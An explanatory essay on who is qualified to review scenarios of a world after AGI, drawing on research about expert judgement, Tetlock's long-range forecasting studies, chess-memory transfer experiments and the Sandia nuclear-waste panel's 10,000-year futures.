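# Who can review scenarios of a world after AGI

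## What reviewing a scenario of a world after AGI involves

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. A post-AGI scenario is a detailed account of how a society works, or comes about, once such AI exists. Charities, research groups and contest entrants write these scenarios, and their funders and publishers often want an outside opinion. A reviewer is anyone who gives such an opinion on a scenario, report or forecast that someone else wrote. Reviewers are often domain experts, people with recognised training or work in a field the scenario involves, such as economics or military strategy.

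Researchers disagree about where AGI begins. Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), require the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They measure this with the tests psychologists use on people, which give a score from 0% to 100%. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both definitions as too closely tied to humans, and argues that human thinking is not general.

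When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both said that AGI was here. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test, and there is no generally accepted test. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) found that researchers disagree widely about whether AGI has arrived. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks it arrived with the first large language models. Joscha Bach, one of the field's pioneers, thinks a system that has to read the whole internet to get this far shouldn't be called "general".

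If Agüera y Arcas is right, "five years after AGI" is roughly now, and a scenario set then could be quite dull. Under stricter definitions of AGI, the world five years later might be unrecognisable. So a reviewer who does not know which definition the writer used cannot tell whether the scenario's pace is too fast or too slow.

The Future of Life Institute's 2022 *Worldbuilding competition*, which drew 144 teams from 44 countries, is an example of what a reviewer may have to assess. The institute, a charity concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, required each scenario to be set in 2045, with AGI having existed for at least five years, the US, EU and China in uneasy balance, and no major war having occurred. Entrants had to supply a timeline with two events and one statistic for every year from 2022, two short stories, a piece of art, music or video, and answers to a set of prompts.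 The prompts, listed in the contest announcement, covered how the world keeps AGI under control, how it avoided an arms race, who holds power in Beijing and Brussels, how the distribution of wealth changed, how long the richest 1% and poorest 20% live, and which human rights are in better or worse shape than in 2022.

### Three jobs with one name

People use "review" for at least three different things one might do with such a document.

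Reviewing can mean scoring entries in a contest. The Future of Life Institute wanted worlds that were plausible, aspirational and consistent with its ground rules, and it told entrants that worldbuilding is not prediction. In the interview *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI’s Worldbuilding Contest*, one of the organisers added that a world should make sense, obey the laws of physics and have believable technology for its date. A judge could therefore give top marks to a world with a one in a thousand chance of happening. The judge may even think the contest's premise is false. GPU World's *What if the world had one GPU per person?* (2026), a story contest set around 2040, requires entrants to assume that AI stopped getting smarter on 1 September 2026. The criteria may also have little to do with plausibility. When Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, held an essay contest on AGI, 67%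 of the marks depended on how far an essay changed a judge's beliefs about the chance of AGI by 2043 or the threat it might pose. A correct essay would do badly on that criterion if the judge already agreed with it.

A reviewer commenting on a report reads a long argument and writes back about what is wrong with it, usually in prose and often without a grade. The author, or anyone else, can then check whether the objections hold, so the reviewer's track record matters less than in the other two jobs.

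The remaining task is to estimate probabilities, such as the chance of AGI before 2040 or of mass unemployment if it arrives. The reviewers may be superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts on short-run, mostly geopolitical questions. They have disagreed sharply with domain experts about the chance of human extinction. Probabilities are the only product of review that can eventually be checked against events, but for a claim about 2060 the check will come too late to help anyone choose reviewers today.

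"Experts reviewed the scenario" therefore means almost nothing unless the reader knows which job they did. They may have scored the scenario in a contest, estimated its probability, or commented on it, and a high score or friendly comments don't mean they thought it was probable.

### When an expert's judgement deserves trust

Psychologists have a fairly good account of where expert judgement can be relied on, and it is not encouraging for scenarios. The standard statement is by Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Daniel Kahneman had spent a career documenting errors of judgement, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options. They expected to disagree and found that they mostly did not. Skilled intuition, they concluded, needs two things:

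1. A regular environment, in which stable relationships connect the cues an expert can observe with what happens next.
2. A real opportunity to learn those relationships, through long practice with feedback that is quick and unambiguous.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some could spot infants developing dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. Stock pickers don't meet the first, because a share price would already reflect any public cue that predicted it. Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasts in the same class as stock picking, citing Philip Tetlock's tests of political experts. They also warn that an expert's confidence is not a reliable sign of accuracy. People feel sure when their information is consistent, even if it is poor, and a well-made scenario is designed to be consistent.

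Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, had approached the same problem by sorting occupations. Some researchers had found experts excellent and others had found them hopeless, which Shanteau explained by the different kinds of work they had studied. In Kahneman and Klein's account of his lists, the good performers were livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. Experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts did poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists because they were good at some of their tasks and bad at others. The fields on the good list tend to have predictable outcomes, plenty of repetition, good feedback, and a subject that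 doesn't change while the expert is judging it.

Weather forecasters, the textbook success, are missing from that account. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) cites a study in which it rained 90% of the time when forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain. The weather changes, so it fails one of Shanteau's tests, but the cues are reliable and forecasters learn within 24 hours whether it rained, every working day for years. Even so, they forecast temperature and rain better than hail.

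A growth economist, who studies why economies expand faster or slower over decades, is in a more mixed position. Statistics from many countries over many years contain regularities to learn from, but economists get little feedback on their long forecasts. A thirty-year forecast comes due perhaps once in a career, and by then so much else has happened that it is hard to say what the result proved. Economists also study human behaviour, which changes. On Shanteau's criteria, long-range forecasting looks closer to the stockbroker's work than to the soil judge's. However, economists get plenty of practice at other questions, such as whether a growth figure is compatible with an investment figure.

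Someone reviewing a scenario set in 2060 meets neither of Kahneman and Klein's conditions and does badly on everything in Shanteau's list. Nobody has ever matched cues from the 2020s with the outcomes of a society decades after AGI, so if there are regularities, nobody has had the chance to learn them. The reviewer won't get feedback until 2060. What they are judging is also changeable, depends largely on human behavior, and will happen only once.

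Experts also learn from other people's experience, as Larrick and Feiler emphasize. Medical students start from thousands of past studies, and pilots rehearse rare emergencies in simulators. But somebody had to encounter the illness or the emergency first. There are no past cases of a society after AGI, only cases of other transitions that may or may not resemble it. It also isn't safe to assume that good judgement in one field carries over to a new one, since Larrick and Feiler found little research on whether superior decision making extends across fields.

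A more serious limitation is that Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, the judgement that comes to mind before any deliberate reasoning. Reviewers can also calculate, look things up and follow an argument line by line, and they don't need experience of a world after AGI to do so. The two conditions give strong reason to doubt a reviewer's sense that a scenario "feels right", but much less reason to doubt a reviewer who finds an arithmetical mistake.

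### The whole scenario and its parts

It seems almost certain that nobody is an expert on a whole post-AGI scenario. No one person has professional knowledge of AI control, Chinese politics, wealth distribution and human longevity, and that would be true even if the scenario were set next year. But some people are experts on some parts of a scenario, so asking them to review those parts can still be useful.

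The institute gave "GDP rises by 25%" as an example of a statistic for the timeline. If an entry has GDP rising by that much every year for ten years, the economy ends up about 9.3 times its original size. If electricity use stays flat in the same entry, electricity per unit of output must fall by nearly 90%. An energy economist can compare that fall with the historical record, and so check part of the scenario even though nobody has seen such a world. The entry might still be plausible if the writer explains the efficiency gains well.

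Other parts are harder to review. A labour economist knows how wages have behaved in economies where people do the work, but that evidence does not settle whether wages would behave the same way if software did most of it. So expertise in each discipline probably extends to the patterns AGI would leave unchanged, but not to those it might break. Kahneman and Klein call such uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule among professionals. They add that neither professionals nor observers can easily see where the skill stops. In Klein's experience, engineers and weather forecasters are better than most at refusing questions outside their competence. A reviewer who leaves half the prompts blank may therefore be more useful than one who scores them all.

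Dividing a scenario among specialists also leaves no one checking whether its parts are consistent with each other. The wealth distribution and the account of who controls the AI might each be plausible alone, even if the second makes the first impossible. Somebody has to look for such conflicts, and it is not clear whose training prepares them to do it.

### What agreement between reviewers can tell us

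Nobody can yet check a judgement about 2060 against what happens in 2060, so organisers tend to compare reviewers with each other instead. Agreement, in the technical sense, is how close independent judgements of the same item are, compared with what chance would produce. In this invented example, three reviewers score four scenarios for plausibility from 1 to 10 without consulting one another.

| Scenario | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 | Average |
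|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 9 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A common measure of agreement between reviewers is the intraclass correlation. Scores vary because the scenarios differ and because reviewers disagree about the same scenario. The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between the scenarios. It is 1 if the reviewers all agree on the score for each scenario, and around 0 if knowing which scenario a score belongs to doesn't help you guess the score.

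All the disagreement in the table is about scenario C, where the scores are 4 above the average, equal to it, and 4 below it. The squares of those gaps add up to 32. Dividing by 8 (two independent gaps for each of the four scenarios) gives a variance of 4 for disagreement. The four averages, 8, 5, 5 and 2, have a variance of 6, but part of that is noise left over from averaging only three scores. The noise is a third of 4, or 1.33, which leaves 4.67 for differences between scenarios. The intraclass correlation is 4.67 divided by 8.67 (the sum of 4.67 and 4), or about 0.54.

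That figure describes a single reviewer's scores. For the average of all three, the equivalent is 4.67 divided by 6, or 0.78, so the same scores can yield two rather different figures. The result also depends on which scenarios are reviewed. If A had received three 6s and D three 4s, the reviewers would disagree exactly as much as before, and only about C, but the intraclass correlation would drop to zero because the scenarios would differ by less than the noise. For this reason alone, a jury that sees only polished finalists can look deeply divided.

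The intraclass correlation is calculated without using any outcomes. If the world in 2060 looks very much like D, which everyone gave a 2, and nothing like A, the correlation will still be 0.54. If all three reviewers had given C a 5 as well, the correlation would have been a perfect 1, and the panel would have been just as wrong about A and D. Reviewers who trained on the same textbooks and read the same reports will tend to agree whether or not the textbooks apply.

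The averages also hide disagreement. Scenarios B and C both average 5 and have the same median, but three people find B middling, while one person finds C very plausible and another finds it nearly impossible.

Splits like the one over C do occur. When the Future of Life Institute announced its contest on an online forum, one reader replied that no story obeying the ground rules could be plausible, because superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would follow AGI within a couple of years and change everything. An organiser answered that such rapid change was not guaranteed, and that the rules deliberately held most of the world steady to vary one thing at a time. If those two served on a panel, their scores would probably be far apart on every entry, and neither would believe the average. Some of their disagreement was only about what "AGI" means. Another commenter suggested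 that an entrant could use the term for the AI of seven years before the upheaval, and set the story two years before it. The organisers could learn that some of the disagreement was about the term from the reviewers' reasons, but not from their average scores.

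## How well experts forecast decades ahead

A panel's agreement can't show that it is right, so it helps to look at older forecasts whose outcomes are known. Few of these are long-range. Open Philanthropy found that historical long-range forecasts are often too imprecise to score. Even a precise forecast can't be checked if, when its date arrives, nobody reliably measures what it predicted. The 2025 accuracy results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which compared experts with superforecasters, cover only about three years. Much of the best evidence comes from Philip Tetlock. Kahneman and Klein relied on his tests of political experts.

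### Tetlock's political experts

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting forecasts from 284 experts. They came from politics, universities, business and journalism, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, and made predictions inside and outside their own fields. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) mentions questions about the stability of multi-ethnic states, the growth of emerging markets and the risk of war between countries.

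A typical question had three possible answers. In an example from Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, GDP growth could be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%, and the expert rated each possibility from 0 to 10. Having three answers per question probably explains why accounts of the project disagree about the number of forecasts. The Long Now Foundation (2007) counted 28,000, while WNYC Studios counted more than 82,000, about three times as many.

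Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to the things that happen than to the things that don't. Someone who knows only that governments lose 40% of elections, and so gives every government a 40% chance of losing, will be perfectly calibrated but have no discrimination.

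Specialists forecasting in their own field struggled to do better than well-read people from other fields. On changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators, they also struggled to beat the base rate, which is how often something of the same kind has happened before. Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that knowledge of a subject increased experts' confidence more than their accuracy. Simple rules that projected the recent past forward beat the experts, and statistical models beat the experts by a much wider margin.

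Journalists turned the findings of Tetlock's 2005 book into the claim that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) rejects that reading. It adds that the book did not show that forecasting beyond five years is futile, because nearly all the book's questions came due within five years. The economist Bryan Caplan, who admired the book, objected in *Tackling Tetlock* (Econlib, 2005) that its questions were a severely selected sample. If a researcher leaves out questions that a field considers settled, the test omits those its experts would have answered best. This matters for scenario review because much of what a specialist can usefully tell a scenario writer is settled knowledge that the writer lacks.

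Good forecasters differed from bad ones in how they thought. Tetlock borrowed a distinction from Isaiah Berlin between hedgehogs, who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, and foxes, who know many small things and distrust grand theories. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination. CXO Advisory, an investment research firm, reports in its summary of the book that this advantage held for short and long forecasts and for both experts and amateurs, although even the most fox-like forecasters did much worse than the statistical models. Hedgehogs did worst when they made long-term forecasts in their own speciality. They tended to predict too much change, and they became less flexible as their knowledge grew.

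Someone with a famous theory of what AGI will do to wages or to war is an obvious reviewer to invite, but may well be a hedgehog, Tetlock's term for an expert who relies on one big idea. He found that hedgehogs forecast less accurately than experts who draw on many ideas. Many of his forecasters did well by betting that things would stay as they were, but a reviewer can't do well simply by doing the same, because a scenario that assumes AGI already assumes a lot of change.

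### Forecasts that came due after 25 years

In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock also asked two small groups to forecast 25 years ahead, and by 2022 the outcomes were known. The 1988 group had 13 members, four of whom had spent a good part of their careers on nuclear weapons or their spread. The 1997 group had 34, of whom 11 had written about nuclear proliferation and nine about secession, civil war or border disputes. The others were highly educated generalists.

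Both groups estimated how likely each of 21 candidates was to declare itself a nuclear power and carry out a test within 5, 10 and 25 years. Twenty of the candidates were countries, and the other was any terrorist or other non-state group. The 1997 group also judged whether 40 possible secessions and border changes would happen. Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects because they change slowly, but not so slowly that "nothing will happen" is always right. Over 25 years, 12% of the proliferation questions and 23% of the border questions ended in a change.

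Each forecast received a Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25.

| Average Brier score | Specialists | Generalists | Always give the base rate | Always predict no change |
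|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Proliferation, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Proliferation, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

The base-rate column has an unfair advantage because it uses the true frequency of change, which nobody knew in 1988 or 1997. The proliferation specialists still clearly beat it at 10 and 25 years. For countries that went nuclear within 25 years, the specialists' average forecast was 72% and the generalists' was 52%. For countries that didn't, the specialists averaged 9% and the generalists 13%. On borders, specialist knowledge made no measurable difference.

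This is evidence that some experts have some foresight 25 years ahead, but it comes from a small study. Every case of proliferation comes from India, Pakistan or North Korea. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and for unlikely events they could only choose 0 or 10%. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge these limits and describe the exercise as asking easy questions "in a placid period of history".

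### Why proliferation and not borders

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) replies to three political scientists who commented on the results, and endorses an explanation from one of them, Daniel Treisman. Expertise should help most when causes are moderately regular, because everyone can predict what very regular causes will do and nobody can predict what very irregular ones will do. Building a bomb requires particular materials, machines and decisions, so a specialist can list what a country needs and check whether it has it. But borders move for many reasons, so someone who understands secession in Sudan may know little about Quebec.

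Another commentator, Etel Solingen, suggested that generalists were reasoning from a single theory, that countries facing danger will arm themselves if they can. The forecasts for individual countries partly fit this. Generalists gave higher probabilities than specialists for Taiwan, Japan, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Iraq, which all had a motive or the means but never tested a weapon, and lower probabilities for India, Pakistan and North Korea. Specialists seem to have paid more attention to what holds countries back, such as alliances, domestic politics and sanctions. But the theory doesn't explain Iran, where the specialists' average was 52% and the generalists' 46%.

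Iran also shows how much a track record depends on how history happened to turn out. If Iran had tested a bomb, the specialists' lead would have grown slightly. When Tetlock and colleagues recalculated as if Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had followed Iran, the lead shrank but survived. They write in their later reply that it would vanish quickly if nuclear weapons kept spreading through the Arab world and beyond.

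In 1997 the proliferation specialists gave nuclear war a 5% chance within ten years, on average, and the other forecasters gave it 13%. No war came, so the specialists scored better. Had there been one, their ten- and 25-year forecasts would have scored worse, averaging 0.85 against 0.73 for everyone else. Specialists will outscore other people on any catastrophe they consider less likely, provided it doesn't happen. A good record from decades without a catastrophe is therefore weak evidence about how well someone judges the chance of an abrupt change, and AGI may well be one.

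### Does expertise transfer?

Transfer of expertise means that skill gained on one kind of problem improves judgement on another. A proliferation specialist reviewing a post-AGI scenario needs some transfer, because the scenario may involve familiar countries and weapons in an unfamiliar society. Psychologists have studied transfer with much smaller problems than this.

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon tested a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each player looked for five seconds at a position from the middle of a real game, with about 25 pieces on the board, and then tried to rebuild it from memory. On average the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the experimenters arranged the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. Chase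 and Simon concluded that masters do better on real positions because they recognise familiar groups of pieces and remember each group as a single unit, not because they have better memories in general. Random boards contain few such groups.

Herbert Simon later helped correct the result. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected 13 experiments, and the strongest players beat the weakest on random boards in all but the 1973 study. Players rated 400 points higher, roughly the gap between a strong club player and a master, recalled about five more pieces from real positions but only about one more from random ones. Gobet and Simon attribute the advantage on random boards to masters knowing more patterns, a few of which turn up by chance. *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields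 of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) pooled studies of games, music, programming and other fields and found a similar modest advantage. The correlation between expertise and recall of random material was 0.41, or 0.29 after adjusting for unpublished weak results.

A society after AGI would probably be more like a real chess position that someone has altered than a random one. *Recall of random and distorted chess positions* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) tested altered positions too. Players recalled a position less well even when it was replaced with its mirror image, which keeps nearly all the relations between the pieces. They seem to have learned patterns on particular squares, and not just the relations. A reviewer might similarly fail to recognize familiar patterns in a world after AGI, even if its underlying logic had survived. But these experiments measured memory, and a master who can't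 recall a mirrored position after a glance can presumably still work out a good move in it. *Acquiring Expertise in Science* cautions that findings from chess may not apply to science, which depends more on concepts and procedures.

The task in an experiment by Voss, Tyler and Yengo (1983) is closer to what a reviewer does. Schunn and Anderson (1999) describe the experiment in *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*. Participants had to imagine running the Soviet Ministry of Agriculture after several years of poor harvests, and explain how they would raise crop production. They included political scientists who specialised in the Soviet Union, political scientists with other specialities such as Latin America, chemists, and undergraduates taking a course on Soviet domestic policy.

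Both groups of political scientists spent a long time defining the problem and then proposed a few abstract solutions, while the chemists and undergraduates spent little time defining it and proposed many concrete ones. So the political scientists who didn't specialize in the Soviet Union could still apply some of their method to it. But only the Soviet specialists backed their solutions with long chains of argument. The chemists, who were experienced scientists, did no better than the undergraduates. They may have had the right skills but known too little about the subject to use them.

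Nobody could test whether the specialists' proposals would have grown more wheat, and a long argument can be wrong. A later experiment by Shraagen (1993), which Schunn and Anderson also describe, did include ratings of quality. Psychologists were asked to design a study of what people taste when they drink cola. Those who worked on other topics were as systematic as the specialists in taste and smell, but other specialists rated the non-specialists' designs much lower. These designs were logical but, for practical reasons, unlikely to work.

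Scenarios by intelligent outsiders probably fail in much the same way, and a specialist who knows the practical reasons can catch the failures. But an expert on today's institutions who reviews a scenario set in 2060 is, at best, in the position of the Latin America scholar thinking about Soviet farms. If politics after AGI has little in common with politics now, the expert is closer to the chemist. The expert also has no specialist on 2060 to consult, whereas the Latin America scholar could have asked a Soviet specialist.

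### What would have to stay the same

Tetlock and colleagues suggest that four questions might be enough to reproduce the proliferation specialists' forecasts: whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its existence is under threat, whether alliances or treaties could reassure it, and whether sanctions or military strikes could make it stop. Each question depends on a regularity that might or might not hold after AGI.

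A nuclear bomb will still need highly enriched uranium or plutonium after AGI, so a specialist can reject a scenario in which a country builds one without either. Knowing about active programmes may become less useful, because its value depends on programmes taking years and on outsiders being able to detect them. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that North Korea was five to ten years away from a bomb, and it tested one nine years later. If AI did most of the engineering, the warning might be much shorter, and countries that nobody now considers candidates might become serious ones. Threats and reassurance would matter in the same way only if people still made the decisions and nuclear weapons still deterred attack. Sanctions work on countries that need what others sell them. A heavily automated economy might need fewer imports, or it might depend completely on imported chips.

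Specialists would keep their advantage only if the same causes kept operating at roughly the same strength and outsiders still knew less about them. A reviewer can identify which of these conditions a scenario relies on without knowing whether they will hold. Identifying them is probably more useful to the writer than giving a single probability for the whole scenario.

### If slow variables speed up

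Even if all the causes survive, the 25-year results may not apply, because Tetlock and colleagues only used variables that change slowly, and AI might make those variables change quickly. Nobody has data on forecasting under such conditions. How much they would reduce forecasters' accuracy depends on the kind of acceleration.

Suppose first that AI speeds everything up equally. If an event has a probability *f* of happening each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. A country with a 1% chance each year of acquiring nuclear weapons has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 years, and one with a 4% chance each year has a 64% chance. If AI makes both events five times as likely each year, the 25-year risks become 72% and 99.6%. A specialist who gave the old figures would be badly calibrated but would still rank the countries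 correctly.

Proliferation specialists were only slightly better calibrated than generalists, and nearly all of their advantage came from telling likely cases from unlikely ones. Forecasters showed less skill on borders. Tetlock and colleagues fitted curves to the growth of forecasting errors and extended them. On borders, the curves showed both specialists and generalists doing no better than someone who always says 50% just beyond 50 years. If political events came twice as fast, a 25-year border forecast might be close to that point. On proliferation, the curves showed specialists still well ahead of 50% guessing at 100 years. These projections rest on only three time horizons, so they may be well off.

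It would be worse if AI sped up some activities more than others. It might accelerate weapons engineering far more than diplomacy, or help countries with large data centres far more than the rest. The country with a 1% risk could then overtake the one with 4%, and the specialist's ranking would be wrong as well as the numbers. Tetlock and colleagues expect accuracy to fall faster when base rates are volatile. They also think the best forecasters may be more vulnerable to this than others, because they came closest to the formula above, which assumes a constant annual risk. A proliferation specialist can't tell from that expertise alone which activities AI would speed up most, so the scenario's writer has to state what the scenario assumes about this, and someone who knows about AI has to check it.

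## The nuclear waste panel that judged societies 10,000 years ahead

Tetlock's longest forecasts covered 25 years. In 1990 Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research laboratory, asked 16 people to think about the next 10,000 years for a project on nuclear waste. AI came up only in passing. The government planned to bury waste from making nuclear weapons in a salt bed 2,150 feet below the New Mexico desert, at a site called the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant. US rules required a safety assessment covering 10,000 years. Calculations suggested that radioactive material would stay inside an undisturbed site for 50,000 years, so the main danger was that people would forget about the waste and drill into it by accident.

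The chance that people will accidentally dig into the buried waste depends on who will live there, what they will want and what they will remember. *Expert Judgment on Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (Hora, von Winterfeldt and Trauth, 1991) explains that Sandia turned to expert judgement because no experiment, observation or model could settle such questions. The report is probably the best record of anyone choosing a panel for a question on which nobody was an expert. The project is good evidence about how an organiser might choose such a panel and how far its members might differ. It is weak evidence about how well experts judge a finished scenario, because the panel members wrote their own futures and did not review other people's.

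### How Sandia found its experts

Sandia's staff first wrote down the task and listed the fields it seemed to involve: futures research (the study of possible futures), law, physics, social science, political science, agriculture and climatology. They contacted professional societies, government agencies, public interest groups, journal editors and prominent authors, and then sent 71 letters asking for nominations, including one to the novelist Isaac Asimov and one to the economist Wassily Leontief. People could also nominate themselves. Sandia received 126 nominations. The nominees had less than three weeks to apply, and 70 did so in time.

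Three professors chose the panel: an oceanographer, a geologist and Stephen Hora, a decision analyst who also helped run the study. Six of their nine criteria applied to the individual: evidence of expertise, reputation, availability, understanding of the problem, impartiality, and having no stake in the findings. The other three were a balance of fields, a balance of interest groups, and members living close enough to work together. Each professor rated every nominee and set a cutoff, and nominees who scored above the cutoff with at least two professors got a place. This happened to produce exactly 16 people.

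None of the criteria concerned whether a nominee's past forecasts had come true. There were 126 nominations, but ten of the 16 members were among the people Sandia had written to for nominations, according to the list that Hora and colleagues print. Sandia's early guesses about whom to contact therefore strongly influenced who served.

The professors divided the 16 into four teams, mostly of neighbours:

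- **Boston:** a sociologist, a specialist in law and technology, a futures researcher and a physicist.
- **Southwest:** Gregory Benford, a physicist who also writes science fiction, with a decision analyst, a geographer, and an engineer turned social scientist.
- **Washington A:** a resource economist, a political scientist, an environmental lawyer and a physicist.
- **Washington B:** the historian Maris Vinovskis, with a climatologist, a risk analyst, and a lawyer who studied the future.

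Nobody on the panel was a petroleum or mining engineer, although drilling for oil and gas was the intrusion that most concerned the regulators. When Sandia needed to know how often people would have to replace water wells, the Washington B team replied that it lacked the expertise and suggested that Sandia's technical staff work it out. This reply fits Kahneman and Klein's view that experts should recognize the limits of their expertise.

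The panel met twice in Albuquerque. At the first meeting, Sandia's staff briefed the members, trained them to express beliefs as probabilities, and showed them the site. The members then had two months to prepare, and each was expected to do about two weeks' work. At the second meeting, the teams presented their possible futures to one another before decision analysts asked them for probabilities. Sandia chose this order so that nobody would settle on a number before hearing the other teams. That probably improved the reasoning, but it meant the estimates were not independent, so agreement between teams is less informative.

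### Four ways of answering one question

The four teams received the same questions but chose their own methods. The Boston team listed ways of breaking into the site and worked back to the kinds of society that might do it. The Southwest team worked forwards from politics and technology. Washington A sorted futures by how much people would want to take out of the earth, and Washington B combined different levels of four factors.

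| Team | Futures | Main factors | Chance of at least one intrusion in 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Combinations of the factors, plus some detailed stories | Technology, population, value of minerals, knowledge of the site, local industry | Oil and gas drilling 3.7%; archaeology 3.2%; wells for injecting industrial waste 1%, 29% or 82%, depending on the member |
| Southwest | Technology rises, declines, or collapses and recovers, with or without US control | Political control, technology | 8% for the team; 3%, 4%, 5% and 22% for its members |
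| Washington A | Present trends continue; resource use soars; war or political upheaval; a steady state with extensive recycling | Resource use, guarding of the site, usable information about it | About 41% for the team; 37%, 37%, 40% and 70% for its members |
| Washington B | All combinations of the factors | Wealth and technology, government control, climate, resource prices | Gas drilling 1%; archaeology and science 3% |

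The table leaves out some activities the teams considered, such as building dams and changing the weather, because Sandia's staff did not expect them to release any waste.

The Southwest team's calculation is the easiest to follow. One member thought technology had a 50% chance of rising steadily, a 10% chance of declining and a 40% chance of collapsing and recovering. The same member put the chance of an intrusion at 1% if technology rose steadily and 5% in each of the other two futures. Multiplying each future's probability by its chance of intrusion and adding the results gives an overall chance of 3%. The team worried most about collapse and recovery, because people might forget the waste and then learn to drill again.

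*Ten Thousand Years of Solitude*, by Benford, Kirkwood and colleagues, presents these futures as stories. In Craig Kirkwood's story, oil explorers in 5623 find a strange monument, decide it is probably junk and start drilling. Benford imagined intelligent mining machines that tunnel in from the side and never pass a warning sign. In Harry Otway's story, set in 2583, New Mexico has joined northern Mexico in a "Free State of Chihuahua", whose people dig up the waste for scrap.

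Otway also discussed the merger with scholars of the US–Mexican borderlands, which is the closest the project came to expert review of a scenario. They found it highly credible and objected only to the date, because they thought it could happen within about a century. They knew about the region's cultural ties and migration, so their opinion on the merger was useful, but it had no bearing on whether people in 2583 would understand radiation.

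Otway and Benford also tried to imagine 10,000 years in which nobody disturbed the site, which would require a great many things to go right. If each had an independent 99.9% chance, the chance of all of them going right would be 90% for 100 things but only 37% for 1,000. The 1,000 case implies a 63% chance of an intrusion, far above the 1% to 25% that the team settled on. Nobody knew how many things had to go right, and the team left the undisturbed future out of its probabilities.

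### Which differences came from method

Some of the gap between 3.7% and 41% exists because the estimates used different units. Boston estimated how many holes people would drill per square mile, which came to 0.86 in the first 300 years. Sandia's staff multiplied this by the area of the site (0.2 square miles) and by the share of that area containing waste (22%). That gives 0.038 expected hits, or a 3.7% chance of at least one. Southwest and Washington A estimated the chance of an intrusion directly, and Sandia didn't scale their figures down. If Sandia had counted any hole into the site, not only holes that hit waste, Boston's figure would have been 16%.

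Estimates also differed because people made different assumptions. One member of Washington A first guessed that the chance of an intrusion was 7%, but the detailed answers he gave later implied 70%. The numbers differed because his guess allowed for guards, who he thought might protect the site for many centuries, while his detailed answers assumed there were none. The 70% was a conditional forecast, meaning one that assumes a stated event or scenario has happened. Quoting it without the condition would have overstated his estimate of the overall chance by a factor of ten.

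The teams also seem to contradict each other about government. Southwest gave the US a 0.1% chance of keeping control of the area for 10,000 years, while Washington B gave "prudent and effective" government control a one in three chance after the first 200 years. But Washington B expected that people outside the US might some day live there. If its estimate includes control by a sensible successor government, the two teams may have disagreed much less than they appear to.

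### Which differences came from belief

Boston's figure for oil and gas drilling is low, at 3.7%, because the team expected such drilling to stop after about 300 years. If it had continued at the same average rate for 10,000 years, Sandia's formula would have given 72%. Washington B also expected oil and gas drilling to end within 500 years. Southwest thought people might return to it in cycles of about 1,000 years. Washington A gave resource extraction a 12% chance of causing an intrusion after the first 200 years.

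Differences within a team are better evidence of differing beliefs than differences between teams, because members of a team shared a method. In the Washington A team, two members gave the steady-state future a 50% chance, one gave it 30% and the other 10%. Hora and colleagues describe this estimate as partly a judgement about future values and political will, which they call exceedingly difficult. No profession is obviously trained to make such judgements.

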